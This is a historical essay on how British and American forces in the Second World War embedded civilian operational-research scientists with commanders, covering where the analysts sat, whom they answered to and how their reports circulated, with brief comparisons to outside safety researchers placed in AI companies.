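# Embedding outside analysts with decision-makers: wartime operational research and its use for AI safety

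## What an embedded analyst is and how the practice began

Operational research (called operations research in the United States) is the study of operations, mostly from records of those operations, to advise the people who direct them. It took shape in Britain in the late 1930s, when Royal Air Force (RAF) officers and civilian scientists worked out together how to use radar against bombers. During the Second World War, British and American commanders brought such scientists into their headquarters to study problems ranging from gunnery to the hunt for submarines. The scientists had no command authority, but they watched operations, collected reports, did mostly simple statistics and gave advice. In autumn 2026, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) began placing outside safety researchers inside their companies on a large scale, and the wartime experience is relevant to how such placements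 might work.

By the summer of 1940 Britain had a chain of coastal radar stations that could detect approaching aircraft but were harder to use well. On 1 August 1940, according to official memoranda cited in the Newcomen Society's *Dark Arts, Light Aircraft*, the stations at Ventnor, Poling and Pevensey, half the radars on the South Coast, could not give accurate bearings. A bearing could be 20 degrees out, which at 50 miles misplaces an aircraft by some 17 miles. Technicians could fix the fault by calibrating a station, but they had to take it out of action to do so, which left a gap in the defences.

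The same trouble had appeared in an air exercise in 1936. During the exercise, Robert Watson-Watt, who led the development of radar, persuaded the Chief of the Air Staff that the system was already proved. But according to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, the method of reporting aircraft positions to Fighter Command, the part of the RAF that defended Britain against bombers, failed. The armed services had long employed scientists to invent and improve weapons, but hardly anyone had the job of finding out how a new device performed once ordinary crews were using it.

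### Scientists in the filter room

Fighter Command was the first headquarters to have people in that job. The fullest account is the Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). It relies mainly on reports that the research sections wrote about themselves after the war, which makes its praise of them less reliable, but it describes their work in detail.

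The scientists came from Bawdsey Research Station, the radar laboratory on the Suffolk coast. In 1938 a small team there under E. C. Williams studied what happened to radar readings after operators made them. Several stations might report the same aircraft, each with its own errors. Staff in a "filter room" had to combine those reports into a single track and pass it on fast enough for controllers to send fighters to meet the raid. Williams's team arranged test flights, reproduced the tracks on paper afterwards and worked out each station's direction errors. They found that the best basic method was to rely on distance, which a station could measure to within a mile or two. The filterer took the distances from two stations and placed the aircraft where the arcs crossed.

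The team also assessed the operators and found that RAF personnel who had watched the screens for two or three hours a day over six months were better operators than the scientists. A. P. Rowe, who became Bawdsey's superintendent that year, apparently coined the term "operational research" for this work. Meanwhile, a second team went to the operations rooms from which officers controlled the fighters. One of its members, G. A. Roberts, started with circuits and telephone equipment and ended up studying the procedures of the whole control system, which until then had been the responsibility of the officer in charge.

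After the summer 1939 air exercises, the head of Fighter Command, Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, asked for a section to stay permanently at his headquarters at Stanmore, north-west of London. The two teams, led by the communications engineer Harold Larnder, were there when war broke out. From October 1939 they examined almost every failure to intercept a daylight raid. They learned from attacks on lightships, for instance, that the radar chain missed low-flying aircraft and that operators needed a regular search procedure.

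In late summer 1940 mass raids began to swamp the chain, and Fighter Command asked the section to find out why. The scientists tested how much traffic each person along the line could handle, from the radar operator to the plotter at the map table, and looked for the weakest points. Their report recommended, among other things, that several regional filter rooms share the work that Stanmore was doing for most of the country. Some decentralisation had already begun, but the Air Ministry judged that the stations from Aberdeen to the Isle of Wight might have kept reporting to one room if the section had not argued for the change and shown that it could work.

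### Why a headquarters wanted civilians

A commander is the officer with authority over the operations that the analysts study. Britain's RAF divided its forces by task into Fighter, Bomber and Coastal Commands, among others, each under a commander-in-chief. The commander's staff officers gather information, prepare plans and turn decisions into orders. Most of them have more to do each day than they can finish. They know the service from the inside, so it is not obvious what a physicist without rank could add to their work.

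The Air Ministry's history gives three reasons for the unusual step of putting civilians into an operational headquarters. First, apart from two or three RAF officers, only people at the Bawdsey laboratory, where the civilians had worked, understood radar. Second, technical officers tended to be more interested in the equipment itself than in the wider consequences of using it, while people with scientific training were used to drawing conclusions from results. Third, the civilians could tell their old laboratory what the next radar set should do.

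The practice spread to problems that had little to do with radar instead of fading as officers learned the new technique, so the shortage of radar knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. By 1941, according to *The Origins of OR*, a guide from INFORMS, the American professional society for the field, the term "operational research" covered help with tactics and planning whether or not technology played a critical part. The second reason therefore probably mattered most in the long run, along with how long scientists could stay. Officers rarely spent more than a year on a command's operations staff, while a scientist could work on one problem for most of the war.

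The analysts disagreed about whether the lack of rank itself helped. The head of the section with the Mediterranean air forces thought that a uniform made it harder to talk to ordinary airmen as equals, which an analyst needed to do to learn what really happened on a flight. His counterpart at Fighter Command found little merit in this argument. He argued that senior officers would usually listen to an expert who knew the job, and that taking the scientists into the service would have settled tiresome questions of pay, transport and compensation for injury.

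### Blackett's Circus

A group working for the Army showed how widely the method could be applied. Anti-Aircraft Command, under General Frederick Pile, manned the guns that defended British cities. Its radar sets gave a bomber's bearing and distance but not its elevation, and when heavy night raids began in the autumn of 1940, the gunners had to fire at aircraft they could not see.

Pile took on Patrick Blackett as scientific adviser. Blackett was a physicist and former naval officer who had served on the Air Ministry's committee on air defence since the mid-1930s. He arrived in August 1940 and by September had formed a research group in London, which people soon called "Blackett's Circus". Its members were physiologists, physicists, mathematicians and surveyors, and none were radio specialists. According to HistoryNet, Blackett cared less about expertise in a particular field than about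 finding people who would ask the right questions and challenge military dogma.

They spent much of their time on the gun sites during the raids. One of their first studies compared the aiming errors of a correctly adjusted radar set with features of its site, such as the slope and surface of the ground or a nearby metal hut. They found that these features distorted the signal. The remedy was to lay mats of wire netting around the receiver, which gave every set the same flat, conducting "ground". An engineer testing the set in a laboratory could have missed the fault, because it arose only where the Army used the set.

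Pile was grateful for the scientists' help. His despatch in The London Gazette (1947) describes young scientists, many straight from university, who trained on the radar sets and then lived on the gun sites to advise the artillery officers. Eventually hundreds of scientists served with his command, and he wrote that he never had enough. Their effect on the shooting is harder to establish. The usual figure, from the anonymous online history *operations research* (2019), is a fall from more than 20,000 rounds per aircraft shot down to 4,000 by 1941. That source is weak, and the analysts cannot be credited with all of a fivefold gain. Pile's despatch mentions that 70,000 recruits received their first anti-aircraft training on gun sites in the first three months of the battle, mostly at sites in constant action, and crews that inexperienced would have improved with practice alone.

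Other commanders wanted the same help. In March 1941 Blackett moved to Coastal Command, which hunted submarines from the air. By September of that year Fighter, Coastal and Bomber Commands each had an operational research section (ORS), a group of mostly civilian scientists attached to a military headquarters. The Admiralty made Blackett its director of naval operational research in January 1942. The group he had left behind at Anti-Aircraft Command widened its studies until it served the whole Army in 1943. The United States followed in 1942, first with a Navy group on submarine warfare and then with a section at the US Eighth Air Force in England. The Navy group drew on a memorandum Blackett had written the year before, and Bomber Command's scientists trained the Eighth Air Force section. By March 1945 the RAF alone had 200 scientific officers in such sections at home and overseas.

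### What Blackett thought was new

In 1950 Blackett looked back on this work in the first issue of *Operational Research Quarterly*, asking whether operational research was scientific and whether it was new. He found the first question easy, since every definition of the subject mentions scientific method. On the second, according to the summary in Gass and Assad's *History of Operations Research* (2011), he argued that what was new was the level at which the analysts worked, their freedom to choose what to study, and how close their work was to executive action. Blackett was describing his own achievement, so each claim needs to be checked against other evidence.

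In 1915, during the First World War, the US Secretary of the Navy asked the inventor Thomas Edison to head a board of civilian engineers. Two years later Edison studied the sinking of Allied merchant ships by submarines. Story (1968), in *A short history of operations research in the United States Navy*, judges this work to be operational research in all but name. Edison first had to assemble the data himself. He found that only 6 per cent of the sinkings happened at night and that shipowners were still using their peacetime coastal routes. He proposed that ships cross the danger zone in darkness, by new routes, and spend the day anchored in shallow harbours where a submerged submarine could not follow. To test routes, he built a pegboard game in which one player brought 30 ships into port while the other placed 13 submarines.

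Edison also saw that zigzagging, a standard way to dodge submarines, harmed convoys slower than 10 knots because it lengthened the voyage and so reduced the cargo the fleet could carry. Cargo capacity was his measure of effectiveness, the number an analyst chooses to judge whether an operation achieves its purpose.

Story found little sign that anyone used Edison's recommendations, and thought this was probably because a civilian board was advising the civilian Secretary, while the officers who ran operations had no part in it. That is plausible, though a single case cannot prove it. Much of Edison's plan also concerned traffic in British and French ports, where the US Navy had little power to reroute ships. But his analysis was about as good as much of the work done in the 1940s, which suggests that good analysis was not enough to get recommendations adopted.

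The freedom to choose problems is more contentious. Watson-Watt's definition of operational research, quoted in the Air Ministry's history, requires that the investigation take place "at the request of those responsible" for the operations. Some officers took a stricter view. An air marshal quoted in a Naval Submarine League review of Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War* held that scientists "must stick to their lasts", meaning keep to their own trade. In Blackett's experience, however, the analysts found the vital problem themselves in most of the important cases. The two positions are closer than they look. Dowding and Pile invited scientists in and sometimes set them a question, as Fighter Command did when the radar chain was overloaded. But nobody at Anti-Aircraft Command could have ordered a study of metal huts before someone suspected that the huts mattered.

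Closeness to executive action means that the analyst's findings go to someone with the authority to act on them. This became central to how operations research was defined. In 1947 Charles Kittel, a physicist who had worked in the US Navy's group, defined it as a scientific method for giving executive departments a quantitative basis for decisions. The following year Charles Goodeve, a British wartime analyst, added the words "regarding the operations under their control". His version excludes any study, however good, whose reader has no power over the operations it examines.

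This work did not require advanced mathematics, which came to dominate the subject only after the war. Blackett disliked that change. Gass and Assad report that he thought a wise analyst looked for results plain enough to see without elaborate statistics. The work also gave the scientists no power to decide. According to the Air Ministry's history, they left decisions to the staff officers and rarely, if ever, went beyond advice. George Thomson, the Air Ministry's first scientific adviser, warned a wartime committee against trying "to fight a General's battle for him".

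### Advisers, inspectors and embedded analysts

An adviser is an outsider who helps a decision-maker reach the decision-maker's own goals. Pile wanted his guns to hit more bombers, and Blackett helped him do it. An inspector is an outsider who checks a decision-maker on behalf of someone else. A food inspector, for example, checks a restaurant kitchen for the sake of the diners, whether or not the owner likes it. The decision-maker is whoever can order a change, such as a general, a company executive or an official.

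An embedded analyst is an outsider who works inside an organisation, with access to its records and people, but does not command or manage there. Williams, for example, could watch the plots arrive in the filter room and question the operators, but had no authority over them. The term describes where a person works and with what access, but not whom the work is for, so an embedded analyst may be an adviser, an inspector or an uneasy mixture of the two.

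The wartime analysts were nearly all advisers. They and their commanders wanted the same outcome, and the next raid or patrol soon gave them evidence of whether a change had worked. Outside researchers embedded in an AI company may be there partly to help it make its systems safe and partly to tell the public whether it has done so, and the company may not welcome both equally. The questions to settle are therefore which conditions made commanders act on some advice and ignore the rest, and which of those conditions an AI company or a government office can reproduce.

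## Deciding where the analysts sit and whom they answer to

In 1941 Britain's three armed services placed their scientists differently. The RAF put a section inside each command, the Admiralty built up a small staff in London, and the Army's group worked under a supply ministry. Some scientists worked under more than one of these arrangements, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain all the differences in results. But the services' senior officers also differed in how willing they were to listen to scientists, and the effects of this are hard to separate from those of the arrangements themselves.

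### Blackett's case for working at headquarters

*Scientists at the Operational Level* (Blackett, 1941) records a talk Blackett gave to senior Admiralty staff on 16 September 1941, while he was still at Coastal Command. The talk and the paper led to his appointment at the Admiralty. INFORMS's *Patrick M. S. Blackett* credits the paper with helping to define operational research as the RAF was turning its scattered groups into a system.

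The paper, which is reprinted in the Air Ministry's history, bases its case for putting analysts at headquarters on access to records. The operations room already had all the signals, track charts, combat reports and weather information needed to study operations. These records were secret, so the services generally could not send them to the laboratories that designed their weapons. Anyone who wanted to analyse the records therefore had to work in or near the operations room. Blackett thought that merely collecting the data was enormously important, since staffs often did not know what their own forces were achieving.

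Officers were short of time for such analysis, and in Blackett's view few had the training in probability that it needed. He gave an example. Suppose a technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B, but over some months of operations A has two successes and B has four. Does this prove that B is better? Blackett pointed to the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of exactly *x* hits in a period when the average for such a period is *m*:

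P(*x*) = e^(−*m*) *m*^*x* / *x*!

Blackett left the calculation to his readers. If crews used the two weapons equally often and A was 50 per cent better, each success had a 60 per cent chance of being A's. The chance that A would get two or fewer of the six successes is then 0.4⁶ + 6(0.6)(0.4⁵) + 15(0.6²)(0.4⁴), or about 18 per cent. The record is therefore only weak evidence against A, and a staff that dropped the weapon because of it could easily be making a mistake. Blackett hoped that this habit of thinking in numbers would help stop people running the war by "gusts of emotion".

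Blackett also wanted the section to interpret between the people who used equipment and the people who made it. A command that needed a new device sent its request through a ministry department to a technical establishment, but only the command knew the operational facts. Without a scientist on its staff, the command might ask for something it did not need or that nobody could build. When the device arrived, the forces had barely tested it, so he proposed treating its first months in service as a continuation of its trials. Analysts could arrange some operations so that the results would settle a doubtful point.

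Blackett also set limits on the section's role. In his view, it should not normally chase "hot news", though it should help with urgent matters if asked. Nor should it be the laboratories' only source of information about operations, because the laboratories needed direct contact with the units too. Another danger for the wartime sections was that headquarters came to treat them as statistical offices. At Fighter Command, the volume of routine figures increased the size of the staff and lowered its scientific quality, until the section began to lose its character as a research group. Coastal Command gave such work to special statistical sections, and Bomber Command bought punched-card machinery and had a small subsection run it.

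Blackett's weapon problem called for excellent scientific judgement, especially an understanding of how much small numbers vary by chance. At Coastal Command he recruited from as wide a range of fields as he had for the gun sites. One member of the section, quoted by HistoryNet, counted three physicists, four mathematicians, two astronomers and eight physiologists and biologists. According to the Air Ministry's history, analysts also needed a practical outlook and the ability to win other people's cooperation, and not every good scientist could grasp the work.

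### Three services, three designs

The RAF's sections came closest to what Blackett described. In the home commands, the head of a section answered to the commander-in-chief for its work, held the title of scientific adviser and could see the commander whenever necessary. This access made up for a lack of rank, since the head's civilian grade was equivalent to wing commander, below the officers who ran the air staff's branches. Bomber Command's section reported to the senior air staff officer and later to the deputy commander, but its head could still go directly to the commander-in-chief.

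Physical closeness mattered too. In 1943 Fighter Command's section moved briefly from Stanmore to Garston, a few miles away, and so lost touch with the operations and intelligence branches. According to the Air Ministry's history, its work soon fell below standard, and the section later rejoined the headquarters. But analysts at headquarters could still be left out of decisions. Early on at Coastal Command, a meeting with no analyst present chose to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace the 250-pound depth charge. According to the history, this was almost certainly a mistake, because the depth charge remained the best weapon of its type throughout the war.

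The weakness of the RAF's design was poor coordination between commands. An Operational Research Centre at the Air Ministry circulated the sections' reports but had no authority over the sections, and its meetings stopped after February 1943. Good ideas could therefore fail to spread beyond the command where they began. Cecil Gordon, a scientist at Coastal Command, devised a system for planning flying and maintenance together, which raised flying hours considerably and saved manpower. The Air Ministry began extending it to the whole RAF only after Gordon joined its central staff at the beginning of 1944.

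The Admiralty kept its analysts in London under Blackett and sent observers to naval commands from time to time, but had no permanent sections at the commands. This arrangement suited the Admiralty because, unlike the Air Ministry and the War Office, it directed operations itself, so analysts in London could still work near the people who made operational decisions. They could also study matters that concerned the whole Navy, from submarines to gunnery and mining. For the air side of the submarine war, Blackett kept close links with the section he had founded at Coastal Command. His successor there was the physicist E. J. Williams (not the E. C. Williams who studied the filter room), who later followed him to the Admiralty. The Navy's arrangement probably owed some of its success to the RAF's, because Coastal Command had the permanent section that the naval commands lacked.

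The Army took a different course. In May 1941 Blackett's old group at Anti-Aircraft Command became part of a research establishment under the Ministry of Supply, which developed the Army's weapons. Copp (1994) argues in *Operation Research and 21 Army Group* that this ensured the analysts would have very little direct connection with the Army. The War Office soon gained a share of control. In August 1942 the Minister of Supply told Parliament that seven sections were at work in Britain and the Middle East, and that they were the joint responsibility of an official in his ministry and the scientific adviser to the Army Council, the body that ran the Army (Hansard, 1942).

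That adviser was the physicist Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist. Copp dates Darwin's appointment to 1941, but the Air Ministry's history gives May 1942. His terms of reference allowed him to suggest ways of waging war, but the directors who sat on the Army Council opposed any interference in operations. His group did well where officers invited it in, chiefly at the training schools. At the infantry school, for example, analysts wrote a series of reports on weapons and tactics that Copp calls influential.

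Getting to the battlefield was much harder. A section that went to the Middle East in 1942 proposed to study how well anti-tank guns worked. Headquarters in Cairo replied that the study was possible only in the battle area, and that none of its officers except the commander-in-chief could go there.

The Army's analysts seem to have lacked a commander who wanted them, and giving them a better place in the organisation did not change that. The dates do not support blaming the Ministry of Supply. The group cut its ties with the research establishment in February 1943, but a section formed in Italy that June still had no means of impressing its results on local commanders. One of its members thought that a new kind of unit could make little headway without "a powerful sponsor", which the original group had had in Pile.

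Darwin's successor, Charles Ellis, wanted 21 Army Group, the force preparing to invade France, to have a senior scientific adviser with ready access to the chief of staff, a section with its own vehicles and clerks, and a formal link to the analysts in England. Late in 1943 he asked General Bernard Montgomery, the group's new commander, whether he would like some scientists to observe his battles. Montgomery is said to have replied, "I observe my own battles." He still accepted the adviser and the larger section, but he refused the link with England because he would not give outsiders operational information.

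The adviser was Basil Schonland, a South African physicist with a military background, whose rank of brigadier made him on paper the equal of Montgomery's heads of intelligence and operations. When his section reached Normandy in June 1944, he was still in England, and nobody at the nearest army headquarters took an interest in its work. In July two of its members, on their own initiative, studied the heavy bombing of Caen and found that it had had little effect on the battle. By then Schonland was in France and could show the report to the chief of staff. The section, which had been ignored only weeks earlier, then received orders to study every later heavy-bomber operation so that the Army would have its own assessment of them. This is only one episode, but it is the clearest case in the Army's record of a senior sponsor getting commanders to take notice of analysts' work.

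| Design | Where the analysts worked | Whom they answered to | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF command sections | Inside each command's headquarters | The commander-in-chief | Access to records and to the commander | Weak coordination between commands |
| Admiralty staff | London, with visits to commands | The Admiralty, through its chief adviser | A view across the whole Navy | No permanent presence at commands |
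| Army group, 1941–43 | Research establishment and training schools | Ministry of Supply, later jointly with the War Office | Close links to weapon development and training | Little contact with field commanders |
| 21 Army Group, 1944 | With the army in the field | Army group headquarters, through a scientific adviser | A senior sponsor on the staff | No formal link to analysts in England |

### The Air Ministry and the Ministry of Aircraft Production

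The RAF's commanders directed their analysts but did not recruit them. These scientists came from the Ministry of Aircraft Production, which was set up in May 1940 and was responsible for developing and producing the RAF's equipment. The ministry was also accustomed to being the RAF's source of scientific advice.

The arrangement led to a dispute when the Air Ministry wanted a scientist of its own. In the summer of 1943 Henry Tizard, the chemist who had chaired the prewar committee on air defence, pointed out that the Air Ministry was the only service ministry without a full-time scientific adviser. The ministry appointed George Thomson that November. The production ministry's director of scientific research objected that Thomson's duties overlapped with his own and that his ministry had provided all the scientists in the command sections. He even argued that his ministry, as the "producer"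 of new equipment, should appoint and control every scientist who worked for the Air Ministry.

The Air Staff, the officers who directed the RAF from the Air Ministry, replied that operational research was different from technical advice. Many of its problems concerned tactics, supply or the use of manpower, and the production ministry was not qualified to handle them. The Air Staff also wanted to keep each section responsible to its own commander, which was not how the production ministry worked. They accepted that the scientists would have to come from that ministry during the war, but would not let it control any part of the RAF's organisation.

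This account comes from the Air Ministry's own history, so the production ministry's case may have been stronger than it appears. R. S. Capon, one of the production ministry's deputy directors, recruited scientists for the sections and kept them in touch with the laboratories throughout the war, which no single command could have done. Central control might also have spread Gordon's maintenance system sooner.

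But control by the producer would have created a conflict of interest. Analysts had to report how well new radar sets worked in service, and the ministry's own laboratory, the Telecommunications Research Establishment, had developed many of those sets. The history mentions that even under the existing arrangement, the sections resisted a tendency to become a "sales agency" for the laboratory's devices. They sometimes argued with the laboratory, usually to the benefit of the equipment. They probably could not have done so as freely if the ministry had also directed their work.

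The two ministries put off a decision until the end of the war. Thomson resigned in December 1944, and the Air Staff took until 1946 to appoint a successor. In the summer of 1945, the ministries agreed on a division of responsibilities suggested largely by Air Marshal John Slessor. The Air Ministry's scientific adviser would cover the use of equipment and control the research sections, while the production ministry would advise on research, development and production. This settled the boundary between the ministries, but also gave a central adviser control over sections that had answered only to their commanders.

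### The choices a designer faces

Anyone setting up such a section has to decide who will employ the analysts. If the commander does, they belong to the organisation and can stay long enough to learn it. Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command from 1942, thought that scientists on short attachments could never be as useful as those who shared the command's life. The drawback is that the analysts' pay and prospects depend on the person whose operations they criticise. An outside employer makes them less dependent on the commander, but it may have interests of its own, as the Ministry of Aircraft Production did. The US Navy contracted with a university to employ its analysts, and the university had no equipment of its own to defend against criticism.

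Who sets the questions matters almost as much. A commander who sets them will get answers to problems that are already pressing, and will probably be more willing to use those answers. But the commander can ask only about problems that someone has noticed, and some of the requests will be odd. Before the Normandy landings, intelligence officers asked Schonland whether the Germans could electrify the sea by running cables out from power stations, among other things. He considered solving such puzzles an important but subsidiary part of his job. It was probably also an easy way to earn goodwill, since his fellow brigadiers had heard that he was there to solve difficult problems for them.

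Analysts who choose their own questions can find problems like the metal huts on the gun sites, but they may also spend months on something that no one with authority cares about. The RAF compromised. Harold Larnder, who had led the first section at Fighter Command, described the arrangement in a June 1943 paper on how Coastal Command's section should handle its reports. The commander-in-chief had the main say in the scope of the work, but the section could write a report either on request or because it felt it should.

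Larnder's paper, which the Air Ministry's history also reprints, explains who should see a report first. Analysts were to consult the officers concerned during the work and again once there was a draft. The branches affected were to add their comments before the report went to a senior officer, so that the officer could read both together. Inside the command, analysts could write as bluntly as they liked. Larnder compared the section to a court jester, who could tell the king things that would have been an offence from anyone else.

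The rules for sending reports outside the command were much stricter. A report could normally leave only with permission from the commander or the senior air staff officer and a covering letter from the air staff. Larnder imagined a study that found the best way to use a piece of equipment and also found that the command had been using it poorly. He wrote that other commands should hear the first finding, but that the analysts should rewrite the report so that nobody outside could work out the second.

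This was a sensible bargain for an adviser. Officers who knew that their mistakes would stay inside the command had less reason to hide them, so the analysts got better records and franker discussion. But people outside the command didn't learn of the mistakes, even though another command might have been making the same one and a minister might have wanted to know how often commands made it. An inspector could not accept such a rule, because it withholds the findings that the inspector's employers most need to see.

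Under the RAF's design, analysts generally could not take a finding to the commander's superiors. The system relied on a commander who would listen and an analyst willing to speak, and neither was certain. Freeman Dyson, who worked in Bomber Command's section, said in an interview for Web of Stories that the section's head never told Harris anything unwelcome.

A separate group higher up can avoid this problem. In 1941 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, arranged for the Prime Minister's statistical section to examine photographs from Bomber Command's night raids in June and July. According to the Air Ministry's history, the section concluded that only about a quarter of the bombers that claimed to have attacked their targets had done so. Churchill took the matter up with the Chief of the Air Staff, and work to improve navigation followed. Such an embarrassing finding might have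 reached Churchill more slowly if Bomber Command had needed to approve it first. The statisticians could show that the bombers were missing their targets, but finding out which methods and equipment would help took longer, and the section that Bomber Command formed that September did much of that work.

Some scientists wanted this kind of access as a matter of course. The Spectator's *Science and the War* (1942) reports the physiologist A. V. Hill's plea that science should be represented at the level of the War Cabinet, not only within departments. Some questions did need to be decided at that level, such as how to divide heavy bombers between attacking Germany and hunting submarines, which no single command could settle. But reaching the right level did not guarantee a decision based on the evidence. McCue's *Blackett's War*, a review of Stephen Budiansky's book, describes how Blackett's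 analyses of the bomber question failed to gain acceptance amid disputes within and between the services and between the Allies.

Giving analysts the right to go over the commander's head may also reduce their access. The RAF's commanders opened their records to people who brought criticism to them first. Nobody tested how much they would have shown analysts who also reported to Churchill, but Montgomery would not even let his section share operational information with the Army's own scientists in England.

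## Choosing analysts and sending them to field commands

From 1942, US Navy analysts worked for commanders at bases from Newfoundland to Pearl Harbor. Unlike Montgomery, the Navy let its analysts write to a central group of scientists in Washington, under rules about what they could send. The group began with seven scientists, and its successor still posts analysts to naval commands.

### Baker, Morse and the first recruits

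German submarines sank more than 400 ships off North America in the first half of 1942, according to *The Story of CNA* (Boroughs 2017), a history of the research organisation that grew out of the Navy's wartime group. The Navy's procedures made matters worse. In February, submarines torpedoed six ships in a convoy bound for Halifax. The escort commander had to ask Washington for permission to change course, and waited seven hours for an answer (Boroughs 2017).

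In January Captain Robert Carney had proposed a small antisubmarine unit within the Atlantic Fleet, placed "where the dope can best be collected on the spot while it is hot". The Navy opened it in Boston on 2 March under Captain Wilder Baker, who had commanded a destroyer squadron. Baker had spent two months in Britain learning from the British effort, according to HistoryNet, and had met Blackett there. He also read Blackett's paper on scientists at the operational level. Two weeks after the unit opened, he asked the Navy's research coordinator for ten people, five to keep statistics and five to do analysis. He wanted the groups kept apart so that the analysts could work as they would in a research laboratory. Fighter Command's section, which was overwhelmed by routine figures, might have benefited from this separation.

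The request led to Philip Morse, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had been working on underwater sound. Morse was frustrated that officers would not discuss tactics and operations with academics. Baker had no precise question to give him, and later compared himself to an infant who could not describe his symptoms to a skilled paediatrician. Morse started on 1 April and had seven scientists within a month. In May the group took the name Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group (ASWORG).

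These scientists worked for the Navy, but Columbia University employed them under a contract with the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the government's wartime agency for civilian research. Story explains that this arrangement was meant to protect them from military pressure, "imagined or real". For their work they answered first to Baker's unit and then to the Washington headquarters of Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US Fleet.

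Recruiting was hard because radar, rockets and other secret projects had already taken many of the best scientists. Morse found people in physics, chemistry, geology, mathematics and the insurance industry, and Boroughs adds biologists and a chess champion. The Coastal Command memorandum that Baker quoted in his request had suggested looking for "gifted mathematicians, lawyers, chess players".

*Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951) describes what the group learned about choosing analysts. Morse and George Kimball, a chemist who was one of the first recruits, wanted people with experience of scientific research in almost any field, because such people were used to rejecting unsupported statements and finding the few principles that mattered in a mass of conflicting data. In one chapter they report finding the right way of thinking most often among physicists and biologists,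 and less often among mathematicians, engineers and economists. In another they report no particular correlation between an analyst's specialty and later success. The second statement is probably the safer guide, because Morse was a physicist recruiting in a hurry and would have known many other physicists.

They were firmer about whom to avoid. They expected a "gadgeteer", who answered every problem with more equipment, to soon stop studying operations. They thought even deep familiarity with an operation could be a handicap. A brilliant researcher who could not talk easily to people of every rank would fail in the field, where they believed the result depended fundamentally on the analyst's personality. No university taught operational research during the war, so recruits learned it mostly as apprentices.

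### Why Morse wanted analysts at the bases

The Navy began by showing the scientists a roomful of reports from unsuccessful submarine hunts, expecting these to occupy them for weeks. The scientists glanced at a handful, asked for a week to think, and developed a mathematical theory of how aircraft should search. To turn it into flight plans, they needed to know how far away an aircrew could spot a submarine in different conditions, but the reports were too haphazard for them to work this out. Morse recalled that they believed their theory but not the reports, and wanted more data.

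Asking experienced crews for their opinions would not have solved the problem, because people remember exciting events and forget the others. Morse and Kimball warn that even the views of a few dozen veterans are unreliable for this reason. An analyst at an air base could question crews as soon as they landed. He could also learn which kinds of local intelligence were unreliable, and make the report forms more useful and easier to fill in.

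Morse therefore proposed sending civilians to the Navy's submarine-hunting bases. Boroughs describes the idea as "heretical" at the time, and Baker agreed only after Morse refused to back down. The idea was difficult partly because knowledge, responsibility and power normally rise together in a military hierarchy, whereas a field analyst would know a great deal without commanding anyone. He would also pass technical information between a base and headquarters, bypassing the officers in between, few of whom could have understood it. Security officers needed much persuading to release secrets to someone whose only job was to think about them.

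In June 1942 the group sent one analyst to the Miami headquarters of the Gulf Sea Frontier, the naval command responsible for the waters around Florida and the Gulf of Mexico. It then sent others to the Eastern Sea Frontier in New York, and by July five analysts were in the field. At both headquarters the analysts had access to the operational records, worked closely with the operations officer and helped plan new operations.

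According to CNA, Miami was important because it set a precedent. The early field analysts collectively gathered the data used to turn the search theory into plans, and Boroughs credits those plans with a significant rise in submarine sightings. It is hard to say how much Miami contributed to that rise. Most of the submarines had left the American coast by August, too soon for a handful of new postings to have been a main cause of their departure. The group also produced a manual, issued on 9 August, that gave the Navy its first standard procedures for searching for and attacking submarines.

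Later postings had clearer results. Jacinto Steinhardt, a chemist, joined a base at Recife in Brazil that was trying to stop five German freighters bringing tin and rubber from the Pacific. The base had to watch a gap 1,500 miles wide with enough aircraft for four long flights a day. Using Steinhardt's search plans, its forces sank four of the five freighters. At Casablanca, an analyst suggested concentrating Allied forces at the Strait of Gibraltar to keep submarines out of the Mediterranean, and proposed the patrol patterns. Ships and aircraft there sank three submarines in the first half of 1944. Both analysts advised a commander who had one urgent problem and the forces to act on it.

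The group had about 40 scientists when it joined the Tenth Fleet, the Navy's antisubmarine headquarters, in 1943. As the submarine threat receded, it began to work on air, amphibious, anti-aircraft and American submarine operations. The Navy renamed it the Operations Research Group in October 1944. Story says it had 73 members at the end of the war, while Boroughs says it had more than 80. According to CNA, 43 of its analysts had by then served inside 15 commands in the Atlantic and Pacific.

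### The rules for field analysts

Morse sent analysts only where a commander had asked for one, so the group also had to let commanders know that analysts were available and what they could do. It preferred to place analysts at the highest command that suited the problem, because their advice would spread furthest from there.

A field analyst reported to the officer he was assigned to, who received all his official reports and decided who else could see them. The officer also made the final decision on what the analyst studied, although the analyst could suggest problems. Morse and Kimball advised analysts to have the officer agree at the outset that, in return, they would see all the data bearing on any problem they were given.

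The central group in Washington answered only to King's headquarters. Analysts in the field could send it a formal report only with the local commander's approval. They could send informal letters more freely, as long as the letters contained facts, not gossip or personal opinions. The analyst usually showed these letters to the officer in charge, who was meant to read them for information, not to censor them. Towards the end of the war, the Washington group and the analysts at Pearl Harbor also held regular conferences by teletype.

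The central group needed the source's permission before it could repeat what it learned this way to outsiders. Morse and Kimball compare this arrangement to a semipermeable membrane around the group. Information came in from every command and moved freely inside, where scientists could try out half-formed theories and criticise one another, but only the group's considered opinion went out. Morse and Kimball thought that officers who saw the earlier arguments would become confused and suspicious.

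This arrangement avoided the RAF's weak coordination because the Navy's scientists could compare experience across commands without embarrassing any of them. But a commander could still keep a mistake from his superiors, as he could under Harold Larnder's rules at Coastal Command, because the central group had promised not to pass it on.

Morse and Kimball also recommended moving analysts between the field and Washington about every six months. Analysts in the field picked up knowledge that no report contained, and those who stayed in Washington too long lost touch with reality. Commands objected to losing good analysts, but Morse and Kimball thought rotation was worth the annoyance. Boroughs describes six months as a maximum, but the group did not keep to it. One analyst served with the Fourth Fleet in Brazil throughout 1943, and another for most of 1944. Arthur Harris objected that scientists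 on short attachments never learn a command properly, and the same concern may explain why the Navy allowed longer postings.

Morse insisted from the beginning that the scientists should not claim credit for victories their studies had helped bring about, because they had not made the decisions. Story believes this policy did as much as good advice to keep the group in favour with the Navy. The scientists lost little by it during the war, when most of their work was secret anyway, but it made their contribution harder to establish afterwards. Much of the surviving praise comes from the group itself or its successors.

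The Navy's analysts usually remained civilians in the United States and wore uniform overseas, where a civilian might not get a bed or be let into a headquarters. Some had a temporary rank, and others wore a special badge that guards did not always recognise.

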